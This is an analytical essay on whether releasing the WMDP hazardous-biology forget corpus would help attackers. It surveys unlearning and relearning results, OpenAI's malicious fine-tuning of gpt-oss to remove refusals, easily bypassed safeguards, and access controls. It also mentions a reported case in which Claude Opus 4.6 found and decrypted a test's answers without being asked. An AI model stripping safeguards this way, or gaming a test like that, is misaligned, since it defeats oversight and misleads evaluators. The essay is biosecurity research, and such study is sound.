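Suppose an attacker has the whole WMDP biology corpus and a choice of three otherwise identical models. The first is an ordinary open-weight model, the second has unlearned hazardous biology, and the developer of the third filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data.

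| Model | Hazardous biology in its weights | Text needed to match the ordinary model | What the corpus adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | whatever it learned in pretraining | none | repetition, and some facts it missed |
| Unlearned | much the same, but suppressed | around a thousand tokens | a convenient way to recover it |
| Filtered | little | from a hundred thousand tokens to hundreds of millions | much of the missing knowledge |

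The confirmed gain from the corpus is smallest for an ordinary model. The closest published evidence comes from EleutherAI's unfiltered model, which scored higher after training on the WMDP papers than after training on the other flagged documents. This suggests the corpus can help even an ordinary model. But the team had stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on WMDP biology, so it had more left to learn than a good modern model would.

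The unlearned model improves the most, but fine-tuning on a few abstracts can produce nearly all of that improvement. The full corpus might then add some new facts, as it would for the ordinary model.

Only the filtered model depends on the corpus for the hazardous content. The second premise is strongest for this model, although some of the rise in its score may come from better test-taking. Fine-tuning might raise it to the ordinary model's level, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it would go higher.

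An attacker who could choose any model would therefore start with an ordinary one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the hard-to-guess questions, compared with 43.0% for EleutherAI's unfiltered model. A filtered model that fully recovered to the unfiltered model's score would still be more than 20 points behind Llama. As long as models like Llama are available, using a corpus to repair a weaker filtered model is wasted effort.

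This would change if developers filtered the training data of all the most capable open-weight models. The remaining unfiltered models would be older ones that know the biology but reason less well, so an attacker might prefer to teach the missing subject to a better model. A published forget corpus could then make a real difference. How much would depend on how many papers the model needed to learn from, and on whether putting a few of them in the prompt would help the attacker just as much.

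## What a recovered benchmark score says about hazardous competence

Fine-tuning can restore an unlearned model's WMDP score and raise a filtered model's. The third premise of the case for restriction treats a higher score as hazardous competence, but "competence" can mean at least four things. Baking provides a harmless example:

- **Recognition** is picking the right oven temperature from four options.
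- **Recall** is giving the temperature without seeing any options.
- **Problem-solving** is planning a recipe for an unfamiliar oven, or working out from a description why a loaf collapsed.
- **Practical help** is making a beginner more likely to bake a good loaf.

A model can recognise the right oven temperature but be unable to explain why a loaf collapsed. Even if it explains the collapse correctly, a beginner may still be unable to bake. The case for restriction ultimately rests on practical help, because the worry is that somebody will use the model to do harm.

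Nearly all the fine-tuning experiments on WMDP text measured recognition. EleutherAI came closer to testing recall by hiding the options from the model, but the program still only compared four prepared answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues tested recall by asking WMDP questions without options. The medical studies mainly measured how well a model predicted the words of medical papers, which doesn't fit any of the four meanings. None of these teams asked a model to plan or troubleshoot anything hazardous, or tested whether it helped a person.

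### Gaining points without learning biology

The estimate that Zephyr-7B knew about half of WMDP's biology answers assumed random guessing, but always picking the longest option earns 46%. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of $g$ per cent, its expected score is

$$S = g + (100 - g)k$$

If Zephyr's guesses were as accurate as the longest-option rule, its score of 63.7% implies that it answered only 33% of the questions without guessing. Nobody has shown how much Zephyr relies on option length, so that share could be anywhere between a third and a half.

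Guessing also complicates the relearning results. RMU scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, including the answer options, so it may stop the model from using clues in them. Łucki and colleagues raised an unlearned Zephyr-7B from 29.9% to 62.4% with five abstracts. Choosing answers by length alone scores 46%, so a restored ability to spot long answers could account for at most nearly half of that gain. The rest must come from regained knowledge or other clues.

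Luck can't explain all 405 of the questions that EleutherAI dropped as too easy to guess from the options. Even if the three models always guessed alike, random guessing would get only about 318 of the 1,273 questions right. But some of the dropped questions were probably sound, and the models happened to guess them correctly.

A model can also use real knowledge to answer a multiple-choice item without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, describes an item whose options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can through a shallow shortcut, because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and pick the can for the right reason. Making the same kind of inference from virology options would require some knowledge of virology, so EleutherAI's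 stricter version may leave out some real knowledge along with the shortcuts.

However, shallow tricks can produce high scores. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites a decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, that scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without access to the questions. EleutherAI also found signs of test-taking tricks in its filtered models when it disturbed their activations with a pattern tuned on 32 practice questions. This was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores, but it didn't work when the models weren't given the options. The models could hardly have learned the answers to the other 868 questions from those 32, and the team suspects that they had learned general strategies for multiple choice.

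A model fine-tuned on the forget corpus may also pick an option because it has memorised a similar sentence from one of the papers. That is a kind of knowledge, but it doesn't mean the model could use the fact in a situation the paper never describes.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a test designed to avoid this. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves. The scientists then introduced a mistake into a procedure, described the result and asked what had gone wrong. The procedures weren't available online, so a model can't answer by remembering them.

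### Stricter formats and lower scores

On some newer tests, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. If a question has five statements, random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, succeeds only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time, so a score in the thirties can reflect quite a lot of knowledge.

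Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that human experts scored 33% on one such test, on practical molecular biology. Meta also used both formats in its own test of the knowledge behind laboratory work with biological agents. Four open-weight models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on questions with one right answer, and between 28.7% and 42.2% on questions that could have several. The two parts used different questions, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

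EleutherAI's comparison is cleaner because the questions overlap. Its unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original biology test but only 36.3% when the prompt omitted the answer options.

Other tests require a written answer. BioLP-Bench, for example, asks a model to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. Meta ran it on the same four models, which include its own Code World Model, along with WMDP and several other tests:

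| Model | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench | Virology troubleshooting | WMDP cybersecurity | Hacking puzzles solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 15.9% | 27.3% | 70.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 12.5% | 25.7% | 69.0% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 25.0% | 40.7% | 61.4% | 11 |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 17.7% | 23.8% | 63.6% | 10 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP biology, but gpt-oss found more of the mistakes. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had the lowest WMDP score and solved the most puzzles, while Llama had the highest score and solved the fewest. But Llama solved only four fewer puzzles than gpt-oss, and it did better on another test in which the models tried to break into practice computers. It completed 54% of the intermediate steps on average, compared with 42% for gpt-oss, though no model took over a machine. WMDP scores therefore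 seem a poor guide to which of two strong models is better at practical tasks.

Despite their low percentages, the models could evidently do some troubleshooting on paper, though a WMDP score of 86% doesn't show how much. The virology test uses the select-all format, and all four models beat the expert score of 22% that Meta lists. That comparison isn't exact, because Wallace and colleagues give 22% as the expert average on the original version with images, and both companies tested models only on questions without images.

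WMDP also separates newer models less well than it did those of 2024. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the best chemistry score is 78.2%, from the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Meta measured 76.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model. The two tests may have used different settings, but the chemistry score has hardly moved since Llama 4, while models have become far better at long, complicated tasks. The *Beam* report acknowledges that WMDP doesn't assess whether a model can combine its knowledge in a multi-step task, as Li and colleagues also warned in 2024.

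### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions and used them to check whether the public ones could stand in for more dangerous ones. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on both sets before RMU, and again after it, so they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

This is useful evidence, because removing the sensitive questions could have left a test that didn't indicate how well a model would do on them. But the check used only 122 questions, so a score of around 64% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the scores could look close despite a real difference. It also covers only one model, before and after one procedure. A stronger check would test several dozen models on both sets of questions to see whether those that did better on one also did better on the other.

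The drop in score after unlearning doesn't show much about hazardous knowledge in particular. RMU also removed introductory virology, so almost any set of virology questions would probably have shown a similar drop. The model's chemistry score didn't change, though, so RMU hadn't just broken the model's ability to take tests.

Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues overstate what this check shows by citing it as evidence that models with lower WMDP scores "are less capable for malicious use". The withheld questions cover more sensitive facts, but they still test knowledge, and the check involved no planning, troubleshooting or human users.

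The check also measured the effect of removing knowledge, while the argument for restriction concerns its recovery. Nobody seems to have published scores on the withheld questions after fine-tuning on the corpus. An unlearned model would probably regain those answers along with the public ones, because relearning restores much more than the training text contains. A filtered model would have to learn the answers from the papers, so its score on the withheld questions would help show how sensitive the corpus is, but only someone with access to those questions can run the test.

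### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

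They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Training on a forget corpus instead teaches a model to predict the next token of a paper, whether or not the model can apply what the paper says.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while answering questions and working through tasks. The biology training material included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions themselves, so the model's WMDP score would no longer have meant much. It also included laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles with access to a command line.

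They tested the biology version in four main ways:

- A multiple-choice test covered tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down.
- A free-response test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which a language model graded.
- ProtocolQA asked for short written answers identifying mistakes in laboratory procedures.
- TroubleshootingBench used the scientists' unpublished procedures.

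The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model was also below that level.

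The fine-tuned version generally outscored other open-weight models, but mostly by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three other models on free response. It was clearly better than them on TroubleshootingBench, but so was gpt-oss before this training. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same training, so the comparison probably underestimates what an attacker could get from them.

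### What training added and what browsing added

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and giving the model a browser. The website Papernotes lists scores for each step in its summary of the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In the summary, the fine-tuned model scores slightly below o3 on tacit knowledge, but in the study it scores slightly above, so the numbers are best treated as approximate.

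| Version of gpt-oss | Tacit knowledge | Free response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browser added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Extra biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

The free-response score rose from 0 to 62.5 mostly because the original model refused those questions and the modified one answered them. The browser added about eight points on tacit knowledge and less elsewhere. The extra biology training added almost nothing on tacit knowledge and between one and five points on the other tests. Even after training to find mistakes in procedures, the model scored only about half the 54% that a strong human expert scored on ProtocolQA.

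METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. It paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the experts on OpenAI's three other biology tests. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and added the training on faulty procedures in response to the review. But METR points out that OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would put a model at the "High" level. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on most tests, but not whether it was below that threshold.

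### Papers as training material compared with tasks and tools

The browser results suggest that an attacker may gain more by letting a model look things up than by training it further. They are consistent with EleutherAI's finding that filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included the relevant abstract. If a model can find and read a paper, it matters less whether the model learned the paper's contents in training.

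Journal articles alone also seem unlikely to teach troubleshooting well. Articles mostly report what worked, whereas OpenAI gave the model direct practice at finding mistakes in faulty procedures, and even that brought only a small improvement. This is an inference, because Wallace and colleagues never fine-tuned gpt-oss on a large body of hazardous papers, which they list as a limitation. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that restoring the missing documents might improve the model further, since many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world.

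Wallace and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that an attacker might not get a quick improvement by adding more biology text. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in o4-mini's. After both models were trained not to refuse, they performed about equally well in biology. But halving the biology text is very different from removing the hazardous part, and other differences between the models could have hidden the effect of the reduction.

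The cybersecurity results point more clearly to problems that text can't fix. Training improved the score on professional-level puzzles by no more than the margin of error. Every model scored zero in five simulated networks unless it had hints. The researchers attribute most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management, trouble using tools and giving up too early. A corpus of hacking guides wouldn't obviously help with any of these. When they instead trained the model on successful attempts, it improved by no more than four points.

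This evidence dates from 2025, and newer models are much better at long tasks with tools. This improvement could make a corpus less useful, because the models can search for papers on their own, or more useful, because a model that plans well may be held back mainly by missing facts. The gpt-oss experiment can't show which effect is larger.

No published study seems to have trained a model on a hazardous corpus and then measured its problem-solving or the practical help it gives. Meta evaluated several kinds of problem-solving but left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a potential attacker wouldn't be an expert in developing language models.

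### Whether the model helps a person

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured practical help more directly by having novices attempt biology tasks on a computer, some with language models and others with only ordinary internet access. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with the models and 0.17 without. But on a test of long answers about virology, novices with the models scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance. A gain on one kind of test therefore doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

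Laboratory skill is harder to measure because a novice can follow correct advice and still do the work badly. A written test can measure whether someone can explain what went wrong, but not whether they would have noticed the problem or been able to fix it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory, where novices worked on five tasks with either language models or the internet. The trial took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Because such a trial compares having a model with not having one, it can measure whether the model helps people do the work, but not whether fine-tuning it on a forget corpus would make it more helpful.

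Researchers could test whether a recovered score measures practical help by using a harmless subject such as beekeeping. They would filter beekeeping out of a model's pretraining data, then fine-tune one copy of the model on specialist beekeeping papers and leave another copy unchanged. Three groups of novices would diagnose problems in real hives, two using one copy each and the third using an ordinary model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers would also give all three models a multiple-choice test on beekeeping. If the fine-tuned copy scored much higher than the unchanged copy but its users diagnosed no more problems, a recovered score would be a poor measure of practical help. If its users did as well as those with the ordinary model, the third premise would have the kind of support it now lacks.

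## What attackers could use instead of a released corpus

Even if fine-tuning on a forget corpus made a model more useful to an attacker, the case for restriction would depend on its fourth premise, that attackers have no equally good substitute.

### Marginal uplift as a difference

Marginal uplift compares two situations: what an attacker can do with a resource, and what the same attacker could do without it, using the best alternative within reach. If $S$ is some measure of ability,

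$$U = S_{\text{with the corpus}} - S_{\text{with the best alternative}}$$

The uplift from a released corpus depends on both the corpus and what the attacker could do without it. Suppose a filtered model scores 35% on a biology test, and fine-tuning on the corpus raises the score to 65%. If the attacker could have collected papers from PubMed for a week and reached 62% by training on those, the corpus adds 3 points and saves a week. An attacker who doesn't know how to collect papers would have stayed at 35%, so the same corpus adds 30 points.

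Researchers who study open-weight models call the same idea marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that the result depends on the baseline, which can be the world as it is or a hypothetical one, such as a world where the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The paper's framework has six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024): an analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk that exists without the open model, assesses the defences that exist without it, presents evidence of added risk, judges how hard that risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

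Nobody seems to have published such an analysis for a forget corpus. A similar gap exists for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues complained in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare these models systematically with what is already available.

### Forget corpora that language models write

The most obvious cheap substitute is a corpus written by a language model. The pipeline in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, from August 2025, needs only the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, named ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it wrote 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary-school pupils to doctoral students. It then wrote five textbook chapters on each of the 800 bullet points, for 4,000 in all. The researchers split these into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget corpus.

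They compared this textbook corpus with the original WMDP corpora by unlearning from each, using two open-weight models and three methods: RMU, circuit breaking and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). They also tried text filtered from large public collections. The table gives WMDP biology scores in per cent, where 25 is chance and a lower score means more thorough unlearning.

| Model and method | Before | Expert corpus | Machine-written textbook | Filtered public text |
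|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 67.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| Mistral, circuit breaking | 67.5 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| Mistral, ELM | 67.5 | 32.3 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0 | 27.8 | 49.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3, circuit breaking | 71.0 | 29.2 | 37.7 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 71.0 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 39.6 |

With Mistral and RMU, the textbook worked exactly as well as the expert corpus. The paper's figures conflict on whether it reduced general ability more. The summary figures show an average loss of 9.4% for the textbook and 5.2% for the expert corpus, but the three test scores listed beside them imply a loss of between 3% and 4% for both.

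With Llama 3 and RMU, the textbook was much less effective than the expert corpus, leaving a score of 49.2% compared with 27.8%. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose their settings. They picked the runs that best balanced forgetting and general ability, and the textbook runs did less harm to Llama's arithmetic than the expert runs did. In cybersecurity, the textbook's results were much closer to the expert corpus's. With RMU, both lowered Mistral's score from 41.5% to 24.4%. Llama's score fell from 46.8% to 26.6% with the textbook and to 24.0% with the expert corpus.

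The filtered text looks surprisingly good in three rows, but in each it seriously damaged performance elsewhere. When it lowered Llama 3's biology score to 26.8%, for example, it also cut the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 42.7%. The filtered text is also a poor guide to what a careful search could find, because the filters were extremely broad. The biology set came from the keyword "Biology" and the cybersecurity set from "Computer Science".

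Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3 in *From Domains to Instances*. With RMU, the textbook lowered the biology score to 33.0%, much closer to the expert corpus's 28.4% than in the earlier study. But it also lowered MMLU to 45.0%, compared with 59.1% for the expert corpus. In both studies, the textbook worked worse on Llama, either because it removed less of the target knowledge or because it did more damage to general performance.

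### Why good unlearning text can be poor teaching text

These results suggest that a researcher can often remove knowledge from a model without an expert corpus. They don't show that an attacker can add knowledge without one, because unlearning and teaching need different things from a text.

RMU needs passages that activate the model's existing knowledge of a subject, so that it can scramble that knowledge. One sample sentence from the biology textbook recommends working with local communities and indigenous peoples on biosecurity. Another describes drinking tea as a health custom. Neither teaches anything dangerous, yet unlearning with a corpus of such sentences reduced Mistral's accuracy almost to chance. The textbook is also much smaller than the WMDP papers, at a million tokens (assuming 50 per sentence) compared with perhaps 245 million.

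The clearest evidence comes from models that wrote their own forget corpora. Using circuit breaking, the researchers lowered Mistral's biology score to 27.2% with a textbook that Mistral had written, slightly below the 28.0% they reached with the expert papers. Mistral wrote it from a subject name alone, so the text can't have held much that Mistral didn't already know. As training material for Mistral, it would have been nearly worthless. (Llama 3 was a worse author for this purpose: its own textbook only lowered its score to 53.1%.)

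Xu and colleagues developed the idea further by having Llama 3 write the corpus. In biology, its text beat the expert corpus, with a score of 26.5% after RMU and less damage to MMLU. They argue that unlearning text needs to match, but not exceed, what the model learned in pretraining. The method worked less well in cybersecurity, where ELM left a score of 33.9% with the model's own text and 27.1% with the expert corpus. They attribute this to Llama's weaker knowledge of the subject. A filtered model is the extreme case, since it would have to write about material its developer removed from its training data.

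Some text is probably also good teaching material but a poor forget corpus. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* tests write-ups from hacking competitions, in which people explain how they solved real puzzles. These seem like good teaching material, but when RMU used them as the forget corpus, Mistral's score on school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%.

### Tests of synthetic text as teaching material

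An attacker could ask a more knowledgeable model to write the textbook. If that model had open weights, the attacker could use it directly instead of teaching a less knowledgeable one, unless the latter had some other advantage, such as better reasoning. A closed model would have safeguards, but these may not be much of an obstacle. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of participants with access to 2025 models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards.

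No published experiment seems to have used a machine-written hazardous textbook to teach a filtered model. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary subjects. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Their synthetic textbooks resembled the unlearning ones in that a model wrote them from keywords and outlines, without a source text. Models trained only on these textbooks were notably worse at predicting other text than models trained on web pages, though a mixture with one third textbooks eventually beat web pages alone. The results suggest that fluent explanatory prose can be poor training data. However, the study pretrained models from scratch and used a general test, so it did not measure how many facts about one subject a model would learn from such prose.

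Text based on real documents does better. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, ranging from science fiction to journalism. The model initially answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. Training on the documents themselves lowered its score slightly. The team then had GPT-4 write about the people, places and ideas in each document and how they were connected, which expanded 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Training on that text raised the score to 56.2%.

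Yang and colleagues say that the new text "rearranges" the knowledge in the documents without adding any. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, the new text may state the link between A and C, which a model trained on the originals could miss. This can make the knowledge easier to learn, but somebody still has to supply the documents.

Training on the raw documents failed for Yang and colleagues, but ordinary training on the WMDP papers raised scores in EleutherAI's experiment, probably because the WMDP corpus is nearly 200 times as large. Papers on related topics also repeat one another, so the same fact appears in many forms. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes that plain further training "proves ineffective" only for small corpora. An attacker who gathered a few dozen well-chosen papers might therefore find that training on them alone teaches a model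 little.

Synthetic text also introduces errors. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a student model learns its teacher model's false statements when nobody checks the text against sources. An attacker without expertise couldn't check it. Such errors matter more in a long procedure than on a test, because one wrong step may ruin all the work that follows.

### Searching, prompting and choosing a better model

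EleutherAI's comparison of the WMDP papers with the documents its classifier selected seems to be the only direct test of a substitute as fine-tuning material. The papers did better, which is evidence for the fourth premise. That evidence is a little stronger than it looks, because the classifier was trained on the forget corpus and an outsider's search would not have had that help. But a fairer comparison would use questions written from neither collection.

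Most attackers, though, would have little reason to settle for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues tested several alternatives on the same questions, so their results allow a rare side-by-side comparison:

| Model | Help it received | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | training on the documents | below 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | training on text synthesised from them | 56.2 |
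| Llama 3 8B | a search tool that put passages in the prompt | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | synthesised text and the search tool | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | none | 51.3 |
| GPT-4 | the right document in the prompt | 86.1 |

Giving Llama a search tool helped more than training it on hundreds of millions of tokens of specially written text, and combining the two added only about two points over search alone. Switching to a stronger model, GPT-4, and giving it the correct document helped far more than either. Llama's search tool found the right article more than 99% of the time, so most of that gap must come from the model.

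Training has since caught up somewhat with search. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that a model trained on existing kinds of synthetic text still did 4.6% worse, in relative terms, than one with a search tool. Their own method beat the search tool in five of six settings, by 2.6% on average, but it started from the source documents and needed a great deal of generated text for that small advantage. Combining training with search gave a larger gain of 9.1%.

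These questions were unusually easy to answer by searching because each one named the article it was about. Someone with a practical problem in biology doesn't know which paper contains the answer, or whether any paper does. A specialist corpus could narrow the search, but it would be useful only if it did so better than PubMed's search engine and AI research assistants.

Replacing a weak filtered model with a stronger open-weight one takes even less effort. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the company's biology evaluations. The comparison covers models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since.

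### The case that small savings matter

The substitutes discussed so far look good mostly to someone who knows how to use them. The opposing view is that the least skilled attackers may never find the right paper or think of the right search, so a released corpus that saves an expert one afternoon could keep a novice from giving up.

The novice study offers some evidence for this. Language models helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a set of long-answer virology tasks, for which the researchers had given participants the key published paper at the start. They suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants still had to read the paper but no longer had to find it. If so, finding the paper was a large part of what the novices couldn't do alone.

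This is only a hypothesis, and these tasks had other flaws. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and did not give the models the paper, and some models refused to answer. An expert had also picked that one paper for the task, so the result supports guarding short reading lists more than guarding a large, unranked corpus.

Better information doesn't guarantee practical success either. In the 153-person laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, only 5.2% of the novices with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The models did seem to help people get further before failing. More people in that group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task,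 with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Something other than access to text held most of them back, at least with the models of mid-2025.

Another objection is that small increases in risk add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. If regulators approve every release that is only slightly riskier than what already exists, they may end up accepting a risk they would have rejected at the start. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about open-weight models and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase. The objection applies to forget corpora because each published corpus becomes the substitute that makes the next one look harmless. The 2025 report's remedy is to set a limit on total risk before measuring increases. Nobody has proposed such a limit for datasets,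 and it is unclear what units it would use.

The invented numbers from earlier show how much the least skilled could matter. If 90 of 100 attackers could build the substitute and gain only 3 points from the corpus, while the other ten would gain 30, the average uplift is

$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 30 = 5.7$$

and the ten account for more than half of it. But this assumes that those ten, who can't collect papers, can nevertheless fine-tune a model on them.

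### Who can fine-tune at all

Wallace and colleagues imagined an expert, well-funded attacker, but other attacks require less skill and money. They note that even assembling some of their biology training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Ordinary training on a file of text is far simpler, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one attack on a filtered model costs less than $100. The attacker still has to prepare the data, get the training to run and notice when the training has damaged the model, although AI coding tools can now do much of this work.

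An attacker can have the skills to train a model without those needed to judge biology, or the reverse. No study has compared these groups, so the table is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Attacker | Able to fine-tune? | Best substitute | What the biology corpus probably adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice in both fields | not without help | an AI assistant that searches the web | almost nothing directly |
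| Biologist with little computing skill | perhaps, with AI tools | their own knowledge of the literature | some saved collecting |
| Programmer with little biology | yes | a stronger open-weight model with a search tool | a selection they couldn't make, and saved collecting |
| Well-funded group with both skills | yes | a collection of their own | a few days |

A released corpus would most help a programmer who knows little biology. This person could train a model on 24,500 papers but would struggle to choose the papers or judge the model's answers. They would probably do better to start with a stronger model and a search tool. The corpus would be most useful to them if all the strong open-weight models have had hazardous biology filtered out and the missing material is too scattered for a search tool to find.

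Novices could also benefit from a forget corpus without fine-tuning a model themselves. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published many "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, with the refusals trained away. Someone with the right skills could likewise fine-tune a model on a forget corpus and post it for others to download, so the number of attackers who can fine-tune is a poor measure of how many could benefit. But the person who posts the model may also be able to assemble a substitute corpus, so withholding the original would stop this only if training on its papers gave the model knowledge that training on the substitute would not.

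## Ways of restricting access, their costs and their limits

The fifth premise is that a restriction prevents enough harm to justify its cost. When the harm is a pandemic, almost any restriction appears to meet this condition. Suppose an access form takes a day of work from each of 200 research groups, worth $100,000 in total, and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The form would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a pandemic by one in 100 million.

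That calculation justifies too much, since it would also support taking the papers off PubMed. It also includes the researchers' time but omits the safety work they might have done with it. If the form stops one group from finding a flaw in a safeguard that developers rely on, it could raise the probability of a pandemic by more than one in 100 million. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely. It makes more sense to ask whom each kind of restriction would stop and whose work it would delay.

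### Why nobody can take a release back

Axios points out that nobody can recall high-risk biological data once it reaches the open web. A publisher can delete the original file, but not other people's copies or what models have already learned from it. Companies also gather web text automatically for pretraining, so a published corpus could end up in future models unintentionally.

A restriction can be lifted at any time, which is a good reason to start with one when the danger is uncertain and better evidence is coming. This argument is weaker for the biology corpus than for new laboratory data, because the papers were already public and a restriction withholds only the collection.

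A restricted file can also escape. If each recipient has a probability $q$ of leaking it, and they act independently, the probability that nobody has leaked it after $n$ recipients is

$$P(\text{no leak}) = (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1%, the chance of no leak is about 37% after 100 recipients and 5% after 300. The 1% is invented, and nobody seems to have published how many people received the biology corpus. A leak wouldn't make the restriction worthless, because a novice is less likely to find a copy that few people know about than a link on the project's front page. But each approval weakens the protection, even if every applicant is honest.

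### Terms, identity checks and approval

Open release lets anyone download the corpus and check a published result. The least restrictive alternative is a click-through page, where users log in and accept terms before downloading.

In *Bioinfohazards*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu argues that even minor barriers would help, because biological data can be accessed anonymously by default. Such barriers would plausibly deter people who are careless, merely curious or unwilling to leave a record, but a determined person will open an account under a false name.

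AI agents may weaken light barriers further. Introducing the interview, the host describes an incident that Anthropic had reported. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't solve a test problem, so without being told to, it found the test's dataset on Hugging Face and decrypted the answers. That kind of encryption is designed to keep answers out of training data, not to stop an intelligent reader.

Identity checks make false names harder to use. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) suggest combining these checks with physical security keys, logs of who downloaded what, and watermarks for tracing a leaked copy to its source. They admit that watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data.

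As a crude alternative, the distributor of a text corpus could leave a different ten papers out of each recipient's copy and identify a leaker from the gaps. Losing ten papers out of 24,453 would make no noticeable difference to research. However, two recipients could fill the gaps by comparing copies, and a leaked copy would remain in circulation even if the distributor identified its source.

Checks can also exclude independent researchers. The original WMDP form accepted applicants with no affiliation, but a system that relied on universities to vouch for their staff would turn them away. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for how models refuse biological questions, notes that neighbouring fields verify users through their institutions but that nobody has done this systematically for AI biosecurity.

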